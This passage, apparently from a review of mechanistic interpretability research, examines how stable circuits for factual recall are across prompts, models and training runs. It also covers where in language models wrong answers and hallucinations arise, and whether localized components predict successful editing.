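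The scoring formula also adds noise. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same dataset and compared the circuits found on each. The standard method, EAP-IG, which Li and Subramani also used, moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps. It averages the gradient (how sensitive the answer is to a component's output) over the steps and multiplies this average by the total change in that output. Wu and colleagues instead weighted each step's gradient by the change in the output during that step.

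Suppose a component's output rises by 0.1 and then by 0.9, with a gradient of 10 at the first step and 1 at the second. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change of 1, which gives a score of 5.5. The weighted version multiplies each gradient by the change at its own step, which gives 10 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.9. This score is lower because the output changed little at the step where the answer was most sensitive to it. Circuits found with the weighted version were at least as stable across samples as those found with EAP-IG, and often more stable.

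Wu and colleagues found two groups of templates. Neither the search nor the scoring can easily explain this split, because circuits within each group did overlap. But low overlap between the groups doesn't prove that the model computes the answer differently for each one. Researchers can test this by running prompts from one group through a circuit found on the other and checking whether the model stays accurate.

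Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that such a transfer test can detect separate routes when they exist. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads from the last three of the four layers damaged copying and spared the memorised answers, and removing the MLP blocks did the reverse.

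In these six models, circuits from repeated searches for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21. Parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. The test therefore detected a real difference in mechanism, which it had not done for word frequency. The memorised table is a very simple kind of factual recall, but the two rules differ far more than two wordings of a question about France would.

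For real facts, a researcher could run the search at least three times on each wording and keep the heads that most searches find. The next step would be to test each wording with only the heads found for the other, leaving the MLP blocks intact. If the model still ranks "Paris" first, the heads in one list can substitute for those in the other. If it ranks "Paris" first with a wording's own heads but not with the other wording's heads, the two wordings use different heads to reach the same fact.

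## Whether findings hold in other domains and models

If rewording a question can change the leading heads, a new topic or model could change them more. Layer-level results should hold more often across such changes, if only because they are less precise. If recall happens in the first third of one model's layers, the same claim about an unrelated model has about a one-in-three chance of being right by luck, compared with about one in a thousand for a claim about one head among 1,024. A match between models in depth is therefore easier to find than a match in heads, and it is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism.

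### The suppressing heads on other prompts

Ortu and colleagues found that amplifying two attention heads in GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10, makes the model rank the true answer above the false one on about half of prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Two groups at the University of Amsterdam each reproduced this result but found that it depends heavily on the choice of prompts.

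Ortu and colleagues wrote that the model completes their prompts correctly when the false sentence is left out. Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small did so on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B on 9,137. The main results held after Dotsinski and colleagues removed the prompts that the models got wrong.

The prompts also covered topics unevenly, with more than half about vehicles or computers. Nearly all of these asked which company makes a product. The product's name usually began with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator", so the model could copy the right answer from the subject. When Dotsinski and colleagues split the prompts by topic, amplifying the two heads made the true answer win most of the time in only three categories: vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. In all the others, including entertainment and law, the false answer still usually won.

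*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* measured the effect of these giveaway names directly. The subject contained the right answer in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts. When the two heads' attention to the false word was multiplied by 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of those prompts but on only 23% of the rest. On 45% of the rest, it gave neither the true nor the false answer. Much of what looked like the recovery of a stored fact was therefore probably copying from another word in the prompt. For Pythia-6.9B, the subject contained the answer in only 29% of prompts. On the others, amplifying that model's suppressing heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. Copying from the subject cannot explain this modest gain.

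The same researchers tested whether the heads suppress only false statements or any repetition. They put the true answer in the first sentence, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, amplifying them should make no difference here, but both models became less accurate as the amplification increased. GPT-2's accuracy was below 90% at a factor of 5, and both models were below 70% at a factor of 10. When Pythia-6.9B failed, it mostly continued with "the" or "also". General disruption may explain some of this decline, since attention weights multiplied by 10 are far outside the normal range. But the decline began at lower factors, which supports the view that these heads suppress repeated words whether or not they are correct.

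Wording mattered as well. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with other words, and also replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"). The table shows how often GPT-2 small gave the true answer, as a share of the prompts on which it gave either the true or the false one:

| Prompt | Heads unchanged | Attention to the false word multiplied by 5 |
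|---|---|---|
| "Redefine", sentence repeated | 5% | 46% |
| "Validate", sentence repeated | 6% | 50% |
| "Review", sentence repeated | 2% | 31% |
| "Redefine", followed by a question | 50% | 94% |

Phrasing the prompt as a question helped about as much as amplifying the heads. The 94% figure overstates the combined result because it leaves out about 1,400 of the 4,329 question prompts, on which the amplified model gave neither answer. Across all the question prompts, amplifying the heads raised the share of true answers from 50% to 64%.

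In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found one head, L27H20, that strongly favoured the false answer, while support for the true answer was spread over several heads. Switching off L27H20, or amplifying the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. They suggest the model may lack specialised heads, or direct logit attribution may fail to find them.

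Results for Pythia-6.9B suggest another possibility, that averaging over topics makes specialised heads in Llama look unspecialised. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, heads L18H10 and L24H5 favoured the true answer for some kinds of answer, such as places or organisations, and the false one for others. Their average contributions to the logit difference were 0.00 and 0.03, so neither would have stood out in a ranking over mixed prompts. Yet the standard deviation of L24H5's contribution across prompts was 0.78. GPT-2's leading heads varied in strength but always favoured the same side. Averaging would hide specialisation in Llama if its heads depend on the kind of answer as much as L18H10 and L24H5 do. Testing this would require ranking Llama's heads separately for each kind of answer.

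### Relations with few and many possible answers

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, compared 16 relations in four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They showed each model a sentence with two names blanked out, had it fill in the blanks, and recorded every head's output just before the second name. They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to identify the relation from these outputs, using five examples per relation.

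To find out which heads the probe relied on, they gave each head a score:

$$\text{score}(h) = \sum_{m \in h} \big(W_{\hat{c},m} - \bar{W}_m\big)\, x_m$$

Here $x_m$ is one entry of the head's output, $W_{\hat{c},m}$ is the probe's weight on that entry for the relation it predicted, and $\bar{W}_m$ is a weighted average of its weights for the other relations. They ranked the heads by absolute score and counted how many, from the top down, made up 95% of the total.

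The probe's success varied widely by relation. In Llama-3.1-8B, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for the constellation a star belongs to and 40% for "part of". Precision tended to be higher for relations with few possible answers in Wikidata and for those where the probe relied on fewer heads. Popovič and Färber conclude that the signal for specific relations is concentrated in fewer heads than the signal for general ones.

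Popovič and Färber stress that this result describes the trained probe, not the model's own computation. The probe may draw on many heads for a difficult relation because five examples were too few to identify the best ones. Wording may also affect the result, since precision was higher for relations whose example sentences resembled each other. Removing the high-scoring heads and measuring how much the model's factual recall worsens would show whether the model relies on them too.

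In an easier test with five relations, the probe was more accurate in Llama-3.1-8B when it used individual heads' outputs (91.1%) than when it used the combined attention state (86.8%). Adding the heads' outputs together may hide some information about the relation, but the separate outputs also gave the researchers many more features to select from.

### Early MLP blocks or early attention

The usual account of recall at the subject comes mostly from GPT models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested it on 17 models. These came from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, along with models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models further on the output of its own R1 model. For each model they took 100 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly, and ran three tests at the subject's last token:

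- **Restoring.** This was causal tracing, applied to the attention or MLP output of one layer at a time.
- **Severing.** Like Meng and colleagues, they restored the clean stream but kept the attention or MLP output at its noisy value. If this shrinks the gain, the gain depended on the severed part.
- **Knockout.** They zeroed the attention or MLP outputs of five consecutive layers, then counted subject-related words among the 50 top-scoring tokens. Geva and colleagues had used a similar count, but this one also accepted words close in meaning to those in the Wikipedia passages.

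In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, restoring had its largest effects in early MLP blocks, as expected. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model derived from it, early attention had large effects too, concentrated in the fourth layer. But severing the layers where the effects were most concentrated gave a different picture. The table shows how much of the restored effect was lost:

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
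|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 84% |

By this test, MLP blocks matter far more than attention in all four models, and attention matters least in the two where restoring it had seemed most effective. Choe and colleagues argue that information can bypass a severed attention layer. They trust the knockout test more, in which blocking early attention in Qwen sharply reduced the number of related words.

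These results are compatible. Restoring tests whether clean attention output helps a corrupted model, while severing tests whether a clean stream still depends on that output. If the restored stream already contains what early attention wrote, severing attention has little effect, even in a model that depends on early attention. The knockout test also has weaknesses, because zeroing five layers at once can disrupt the model in other ways, and a word related to the subject may not be the answer. The evidence supports a larger role for early attention in Qwen than in GPT models, but it does not show that Qwen stores its facts there instead of in MLP blocks.

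Choe and colleagues repeated the restoring test with 100 single-token subjects to check whether the model families differ simply because Qwen uses early attention to join the parts of a name, such as "Eiffel" and "Tower". The difference between the families remained.

However, models in the same family did not always give the same results. Restoring also showed that early attention contributed in GPT-2 Large, and the knockout test pointed to early attention in Llama-3.2-3B. The DeepSeek models mostly resembled the models they came from, although the 7-billion-parameter version based on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

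Choe and colleagues could not trace the difference to any single design choice, including the size of the MLP blocks, the number of heads and the vocabulary. Llama and Qwen both use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, yet recall looked different in the two families. This casts doubt on Venkatesh's claim that grouped-query attention causes a single head to dominate in Qwen2.5. Venkatesh compared Qwen only with Pythia, which has ordinary attention, and acknowledges that the two also differ in training data and other ways.

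The exact layer varies even within Qwen2.5. Venkatesh found the most important head for factual recall in layer 4 of the 0.5-billion-parameter model but in layer 0 of the 1.5- and 7-billion ones. Removing all the attention heads in layer 0 cut accuracy by 36% in the smallest model and by 97% in the 1.5-billion one. Choe and colleagues also found an early attention effect in the 1.5-billion model, but it was concentrated in the fourth layer. Venkatesh's ablation can damage any part of the computation, while the restoration by Choe and colleagues covered only the subject's last token.

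### Training the same model again

Model families differ in many ways at once. Retraining a model with a different random seed changes only its starting weights and usually the order of its training data, so it is a stricter test than comparing families of whether the location of factual recall or errors is accidental.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, studied how ten copies of Pythia-160M, trained with different seeds, chose between two names. In each copy, they searched for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, when replaced with those from another prompt, made the model prefer the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. All ten copies were 91% to 99% accurate, but two needed only one head, four needed two and three needed three. In the remaining copy, the smallest set the search found had five heads.

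The number also changed within a single copy during training. The copy's best head carried the answer on 93% of prompts at its peak and on 29% at the end of training, while the copy's accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%.

He and colleagues compared factual recall in three related models that named countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two heads, and the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models needed three. The cutoff may exaggerate this difference, since a pair of heads that works on 89% of prompts fails and one that works on 91% passes. Even so, models with about the same accuracy can need different numbers of heads.

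Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how well individual heads reappear. They trained small GPT-style models, with up to 124 million parameters, between 5 and 50 times each. For every head $h$ in one copy $m$, they compared its attention patterns with those of each head $j$ in the same layer of another copy $n$, and kept the best match. They then averaged over the other copies:

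$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \neq m} \max_j \, \bar{s}(h, j_n)$$

where $N$ is the number of copies and $\bar{s}$ is the cosine similarity of the two heads' attention patterns, averaged over a set of prompts. In one eight-layer model, the average score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Deeper models had a larger dip in the middle. Using AdamW, a training algorithm that keeps weights from growing too large, made heads more stable in the deeper models with almost no change in how well they predicted text.

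The high scores in early and late layers may partly reflect a lack of variety, since Bali and colleagues found that heads in those layers resemble each other more than middle-layer heads do. If all eight heads in a layer attend to the same words, each will have a good match in another copy, whatever its role. Two heads with similar attention may also write different information.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads. Bali and colleagues measured it with centred kernel alignment, which compares the overall geometry of two sets of vectors and is unaffected by rotations. The measures used for the stream and the heads have different scales, so the results don't show how much more stable the stream is. They also don't show that the same layers compute the same facts, because two models can produce similar streams through different computations.

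In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied factual recall itself, following ten relations through 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B. They classified heads and MLP blocks by the kinds of token each helped to predict. Heads that contributed only to particular answers changed most. The set of these heads at the last intermediate checkpoint had an overlap score of only 0.2 with the set in the final model, which means that two sets of equal size would share a third of their members. But that checkpoint came 838 billion tokens into a 2.7-trillion-token run, so the heads still had plenty of time to change.

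MLP blocks kept their roles longer than attention heads did. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this difference may come partly from the method, which used a much higher threshold for MLP blocks than for heads. A block can also keep its role while the neurons inside it change, which weakens any claim that layers are more stable than heads.

### What carries over

A head's exact index should not transfer to a retrained model. Swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged, so there is no reason to expect head 8 to do the same job after each training run. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, therefore suggests comparing models by what their heads do, how deep in the network the heads are, when they develop in training and how they connect to other components.

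Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in nine retrained copies of each of four Pythia models. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in every size of model, but their layers varied considerably. Roles that are useful for almost any text, like this one, seem the most likely to transfer. Suppressing repeated words may be another, since it appears in both GPT-2 and Pythia, though the evidence from Llama is unclear. A role such as supplying the names of capital cities is much less likely to transfer, because it depends on the topic, and because the number of heads involved differs between closely related models.

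Findings about a range of depths transfer between models better than findings about a particular layer. Processing at the subject's last token begins early in all the model families that Choe and colleagues tested, but the contributions of attention and MLP blocks differ between families. A researcher moving from GPT-2 to Qwen can reasonably start with the early layers, but should test both the attention and MLP blocks in each layer before editing either.

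The sequence of steps has the widest support: the model processes the subject, attention moves information to the end of the prompt, and later layers determine the answer. The architecture guarantees the attention step, but the model could move just the subject's name and look up the fact afterwards. The sequence is informative because there is evidence that the model usually does much of the lookup at the subject, before attention moves the information. That evidence comes mainly from layer-level experiments.

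## Whether wrong answers arise where right answers do

Most of the evidence for that sequence comes from prompts the model answered correctly. Meng, Geva, Hochman and their colleagues all kept only such prompts for their main experiments. This makes sense for studying stored facts, since a wrong answer may involve no stored fact. But it leaves open whether wrong answers come from the same heads and layers as right ones.

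Suppose someone asks a model where a little-known Swedish novelist was born. The model may have no stored answer. It may have stored the right town but give another town a higher score. Or it may guess from a surface cue, answering "Stockholm" because the name looks Swedish, and such guesses will sometimes be right. These cases overlap because a model that lacks a fact still has to output something.

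The proportion of errors due to missing facts rather than failed recall probably depends on the model. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports behavioural tests of 13 models. Frontier models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% directly and 11–12% even with step-by-step thinking. In the Gemma 3 family, recall failures made up a larger share of errors in larger models. Most studies of where errors arise use much smaller models, in which missing facts are likely to be more common.

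### Missing facts and unselected facts

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, tried to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has but fails to select. They ran about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank queries through three models. For each query, they passed every layer's MLP output at the subject's last token through the unembedding and recorded the true answer's best rank across layers. (This is a different team from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, who rescaled single heads.)

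Researchers called a mistake an enrichment error if the true answer never entered the top 1% of the vocabulary, meaning that the MLP blocks had not retrieved the fact. They called it an extraction error if the answer did enter the top 1%, meaning that the model had retrieved the fact but not selected it.

| | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
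| Enrichment errors, as a share of all errors | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction errors, as a share of all errors | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The cutoff is generous because the true answer needs to reach the top 1% in only one layer. A token with a random, independent rank in each of 32 layers would do so more than a quarter of the time. Ranks in neighbouring layers are not independent, but the true answer also has an advantage over a random token, since a city name, for example, may rank high for any subject linked to places. Some of the errors counted as extraction errors are therefore probably cases of missing facts.

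To test causation, Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's embeddings and kept the noise that moved the model towards the true answer. They then swapped the outputs of single layers between the noisy run and the original run. The largest effects came from early MLP blocks at the subject for enrichment errors, and from attention in the upper layers at the prompt's last token for extraction errors.

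The result for enrichment errors is hard to interpret. Noise can weaken the false answer, but it cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. On these errors, 86% of the noise samples failed to make the model prefer the true answer, compared with 45% on extraction errors. The early MLP blocks may therefore be where the false answer came from rather than where retrieval failed. The paper also describes the swap in one direction in some places and in the opposite direction in others, which matters because restoring and removing can identify different components.

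Yu and colleagues attribute extraction errors to attention heads, but they replaced each layer's whole attention output. Their experiment is therefore evidence about layers and does not show whether a few heads are responsible.

In extraction errors, the subject's embedding was more strongly associated with the false answer than with the true one (1.69 against 1.17). Both associations were weaker in enrichment errors (0.81 and 0.47). The paper also describes models as less certain when they make enrichment errors, but the entropy it reports is slightly lower for these errors (4.54 against 4.76), which would mean slightly more certainty.

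Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used a stricter test for unselected facts in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They counted the right answer as readable if its first token scored higher in the middle layers than up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other cities when the answer was a city. A substantial share of failures passed this test under three ways of decoding the residual stream. In these cases, the model contained evidence for the right token but gave the best wrong token a higher final logit.

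They then edited the final residual stream to give the right token as much support as right tokens typically have when the model succeeds. In most of the models, this edit ranked the right token first in the majority of failures. But the edit requires knowing the answer, and giving a false token the same support would presumably promote that token too. The edit therefore measures how much support the right token lacked, but doesn't show where in the model the shortfall arose. Most full answers were still wrong after the first token was corrected.

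Ruscio and Thompson found questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format but not in another. They copied activations at the last token from the successful run into the failing one. Copying MLP outputs in the last quarter of the network transferred support for the right answer, while copying attention outputs in the same layers did so less consistently.

This result may be compatible with the finding that extraction errors arise in upper-layer attention, although the two appear to conflict. In GPT-2 XL, the attention layers with the largest effect at the last token were layers 30 to 34 of 48, just before the last quarter. If attention moves the fact to the last token at a similar depth in the newer models, copying only later attention outputs would leave out that step. The late MLP outputs would still reflect the fact, because those blocks read a residual stream that already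 contained it.

### Errors that follow the route of correct recall

Some errors may not involve a failure of retrieval. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model has learned a strong association between Obama and Chicago and uses it where it doesn't apply.

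One study ran 12,293 prompts through Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each wrong answer, it blocked attention from the subject and measured how much the output distribution changed. Errors with a larger change than the average correct answer were labelled associated, and the rest unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

Cheang and colleagues intervened on the subject's stream, on attention from the subject and on the last token's stream. In each case, the same layers mattered for associated errors as for correct answers, while the effects were much weaker for unassociated errors. This similarity is partly a result of the labelling, because associated errors were chosen for their dependence on the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention but treat the other two interventions as independent checks. However, the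 subject can influence the answer only through attention, so an answer that changes when attention is blocked will probably also change when the subject's stream is corrupted.

Other measurements depend less on the labels. In Llama's middle layers, the subject's vector was about 5% shorter for unassociated errors than for correct answers, but about the same length for associated errors. Existing error detectors were also much better at distinguishing correct answers from unassociated errors than from associated ones. A detector's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama, AUROC was 0.86–0.93 on unassociated errors and only 0.48–0.69 on associated ones. When the researchers trained the model to decline to answer, it did so for 82% of unassociated errors but 33% of associated ones.

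Associated errors are mostly about well-known subjects. They made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular, for which 94% of answers were unassociated errors. An experiment could therefore show that errors and correct recall use different parts of the network if it tests obscure people, but the same parts if it tests celebrities.

There is less evidence about individual heads. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) compared the heads that write right and wrong answers in multi-step reasoning rather than plain factual recall. Of the model's 784 heads, the ten most important for right answers and the ten most important for wrong answers had six in common. Two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. These heads carried signals for both the right and the wrong answer, so an error did not require a separate set of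 heads.

### Guesses, and why errors can look late

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, sorted answers by how the model appeared to produce them. Their method, PrISM, builds a separate dataset for each model. They applied it to GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, using three kinds of factual answer:

- **Exact recall.** The answer is correct, stays among the top three predictions for at least five rewordings, concerns a fairly well-known subject, and shows no sign of a surface cue.
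- **Heuristic answers.** The answer is equally stable, but the subject is an invented person, so the model can't have memorised the fact. It might, for example, assign a nationality based on the name.
- **Guesses.** The answer is of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, but is not stable across rewordings.

A fourth set contained ordinary text that did not ask for a fact.

In causal tracing, exact recall gave the familiar peak in the middle MLP blocks at the subject's last token. For guesses, late layers at the prompt's last token mattered most. Heuristic answers had no clear peak. The main evidence that late MLP blocks produce them is that decoding each block's output often gave the eventual answer as the top token. Blocking attention to the subject cut the answer's probability by about 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesses, but barely affected heuristic answers.

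Saynova and colleagues then mixed the three kinds in roughly equal numbers. The average result looked like the usual map of factual recall, although two thirds of the sample was not exact recall. They also examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts behind much of the earlier work on GPT-2 XL, all of which the model had answered correctly. They judged that the model had probably used heuristics for 510 of them, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for it to have memorised.

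PrISM does not compare right answers with wrong ones. All the exact-recall answers are correct, the heuristic answers concern people who do not exist, and the guesses can be right or wrong. But its results suggest that errors could appear to arise in late layers even if no late component had malfunctioned, because wrong answers presumably include more guesses than right answers do, and guesses depend more on late layers.

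For example, suppose recalled answers have a tracing effect of 0.4 at the subject and 0.1 in late layers, while guesses have effects of 0.1 and 0.3. If 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones are recalled, the averages would be:

| | Effect at the subject | Effect in late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (80% recalled, 20% guessed) | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Wrong answers (20% recalled, 80% guessed) | 0.16 | 0.26 |

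In this example, wrong guesses come from the same place as right guesses, but a researcher comparing these averages might conclude that errors arise in late layers. Comparing wrong guesses directly with right ones would avoid this mistake.

The way the tracing scores were scaled may also exaggerate the contrast. Saynova and colleagues divided each effect by how much corrupting the subject lowered the answer's probability. This divisor is small for answers that hardly depend on the subject, so their scores can become unstable, as recovery scores can when the gap between two prompts is small.

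*SymLoc* (2025) attributes false answers to much earlier layers, layers 2 to 4 of Llama and Gemma models, because it found that attention to names, numbers, negations and similar words varies most there. But high variance in a layer does not show that the layer causes errors. Testing that would require changing the attention in those layers and checking whether the answers improve.

### Uncertainty, and signals that accompany errors

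If a model's uncertainty came from a separate part of the network, researchers might be able to study or repair it independently of recall. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested eight Llama and Gemma models for this separation. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe on the model's last-layer activations to predict the share that were correct. They used the probe's output to measure the model's confidence.

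They then used causal tracing on 100 CounterFact questions, replacing the subject's embeddings with zeros and restoring one part of the network at a time. If confidence and accuracy depend on the same parts, each restoration should recover the probe's output as much as it recovers the probability of the right token. In most cases this prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in that probability across the restored parts. The important parts were again early layers at the subject and later layers at the last token. Agreement was weaker when they zeroed whole attention or MLP layers, with a median of 33% of the variation explained, but it was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

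Teplica and colleagues conclude that the same parts of the network produce factual answers and uncertainty. Some agreement is expected, because the probe reads the end of the same stream that determines the answer, and an intervention that destroys information about the subject will affect both. The experiments intervened on whole layers, so separate heads within a layer could still produce the answer and the uncertainty. In some cases, attention carried the two to the last token in different layers.

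The tracing also excluded questions on which the right token had a probability of 5% or less, because there was almost nothing to restore. This removed the confident errors, so the result shows where confidence and accuracy rise and fall together, but not where a confident false answer comes from.

In one exception, for the question "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the residual stream at "Google" increased the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the right answer, "Google". This was common when the answer appeared in the question, and it resembles the suppression of repeated words in GPT-2.

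Detecting errors is a different task from finding their cause. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, built a detector from the shape of each head's attention. For every head, it measures how far the attention weights $P$ over $T$ tokens are from an even spread:

$$D = \log T - H(P)$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the weights. With eight tokens, $D$ is 0 if the head attends to all of them equally and about 2.08 if it attends to only one. A simple classifier takes the average value for each head over the answer and predicts whether the answer is correct.

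On TriviaQA, the detector had an AUROC of 0.858 for Llama-3.2-3B. When van Dijk removed the 10 heads with the largest weights in the classifier, the AUROC was 0.853, and when he removed the top 50, it was 0.872. The heads that the classifier relied on most were therefore unnecessary for detection, presumably because others carried similar information. No head was selected in all four datasets or in all three models tested.

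Van Dijk removed these heads only from the classifier's inputs. The model still used them, and its answers did not change, so the experiment can't show whether any of them cause errors, and van Dijk makes no causal claim. Zeroing the same heads inside the model and counting the errors would test this. The detector may also respond partly to how difficult a question is, since attention within the prompt alone, before the model wrote anything, gave an AUROC of 0.767. If so, it could miss confident mistakes about familiar subjects, as the detectors that Cheang and colleagues tested did.

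### Wrong signs in mathematics

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, compare right and wrong outputs at the same kind of position, which few studies of factual errors do. They study models that write a wrong plus or minus sign partway through a calculation. Qwen-2.5-72B, for example, gave a determinant as 323 instead of 83 because it wrote a single minus where it needed a plus. These errors are failures to carry out a procedure, so they are only analogous to factual errors.

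The researchers collected 1,528 wrong signs and 1,725 right ones from five models' work on determinants and integration by parts. For each sign, they applied the unembedding to the residual stream at every layer and recorded the written sign's lead, meaning its logit minus the other sign's. After excluding cases with a weak final lead, they found that the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network for 70–100% of wrong signs, depending on the model and task.

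Right signs usually peaked as late as wrong ones, except in Gemma on determinants, where only 36% of right signs were late. On plain subtraction, four of the five models also wrote the sign late in every case, and it was almost always correct. Without the right signs for comparison, the main result would have looked like evidence that errors arise late.

A late peak is also expected from this measurement, because a steadily growing lead is largest at the end. The flat curves through the middle layers are better evidence that the choice happens late, but those layers could already contain the wrong sign in a form that the unembedding can't decode.

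In most of the models, direct logit attribution traced the sign mostly to a few late MLP blocks, and the same blocks contributed to right and wrong signs. On determinants, the MLP blocks in layers 75 and 78 of Qwen push towards minus whether the model writes plus or minus. The model makes an error when minus is wrong and later layers don't outweigh this push. In Llama-3.3-70B, the MLP block in layer 79 strengthens whichever sign is already ahead, right or wrong.

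Agarwal and colleagues also compared heads with layers by ablation. They removed single heads, or removed from the MLP outputs only the part along a "sign direction" that separates plus from minus. The table gives the average change in the wrong sign's lead on determinants, in logits:

| Model | Strongest single head | Strongest single MLP block | Chosen MLP blocks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.16 | −0.52 | −1.24 |
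| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −1.79 | −4.25 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.32 |
| Phi-4-14B | −0.46 | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −0.17 | −0.46 | −2.52 |

In Qwen, the strongest head had under 7% of the joint effect of the MLP blocks, and zeroing all the attention in layer 77 corrected no errors. But the strongest head had about half the joint effect in Mistral, where both effects were small, and in Gemma on integration by parts. Phi's head effect came from a smaller set of cases and disappeared when the researchers repeated the test.

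The case for MLP blocks is therefore strong in Llama and Qwen but weak in Phi. It also doesn't extend to all numerical errors, since in Sandoval's study of 9.11 versus 9.8, patching attention corrected the error.

### Whether a located site is the place to make a correction

Agarwal and colleagues next tried to change the wrong signs by subtracting the sign direction at the layers they had found. On new cases where the model wrongly wrote a minus, the strongest version flipped between 4% and 93% of signs, depending on the model and task. A random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923 signs across the whole experiment.

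Phi responded least, at about 4% on both tasks, even though 97–100% of its wrong signs peaked late. Its wrong signs had a median lead of 17.8 logits on determinants, and about 15 late MLP layers contributed to them, so its small response is less surprising than if a single layer had produced the sign. The researchers call Phi the best-localised model, but a high share of late peaks shows only that the sign appears near the end of the network, not that a few layers produce it.

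In Llama, the same intervention also removed minus signs in general, whether they were right or wrong. On determinants, it broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of 72 correct plus signs. The researchers found no direction that separated wrong minus signs from right ones.

For stored facts, the main test of whether location predicts where to intervene is by Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much of the answer's probability each group of five MLP layers restored. They then edited the same fact at nine different layers in turn, using ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues had introduced for writing a new answer into one MLP block. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

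$$\text{edit success} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

If the new answer's probability rises from 2% to 51%, for example, the score is 0.5. The researchers then tested how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained:

| Information used to predict edit success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
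| Causal tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer was known, the tracing result for a particular fact added almost no information about how easily that fact could be edited. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

However, edit success varied little. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer except the last, so the layer predicts success well largely because edits to the last layer work worse. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or making a known answer more probable. In these tests the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more room for tracing to help, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The connection between tracing and edit success was strongest when the edit had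 to produce the right answer from a noisy subject, the task most like causal tracing.

One possible explanation is that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers. Many layers would then be able to store a given fact, even though only some do. This fits the evidence that a model can retrieve the same fact by more than one path. Hase and colleagues do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing shows which states carry a fact during a normal run, while editing shows which weights can change the output.

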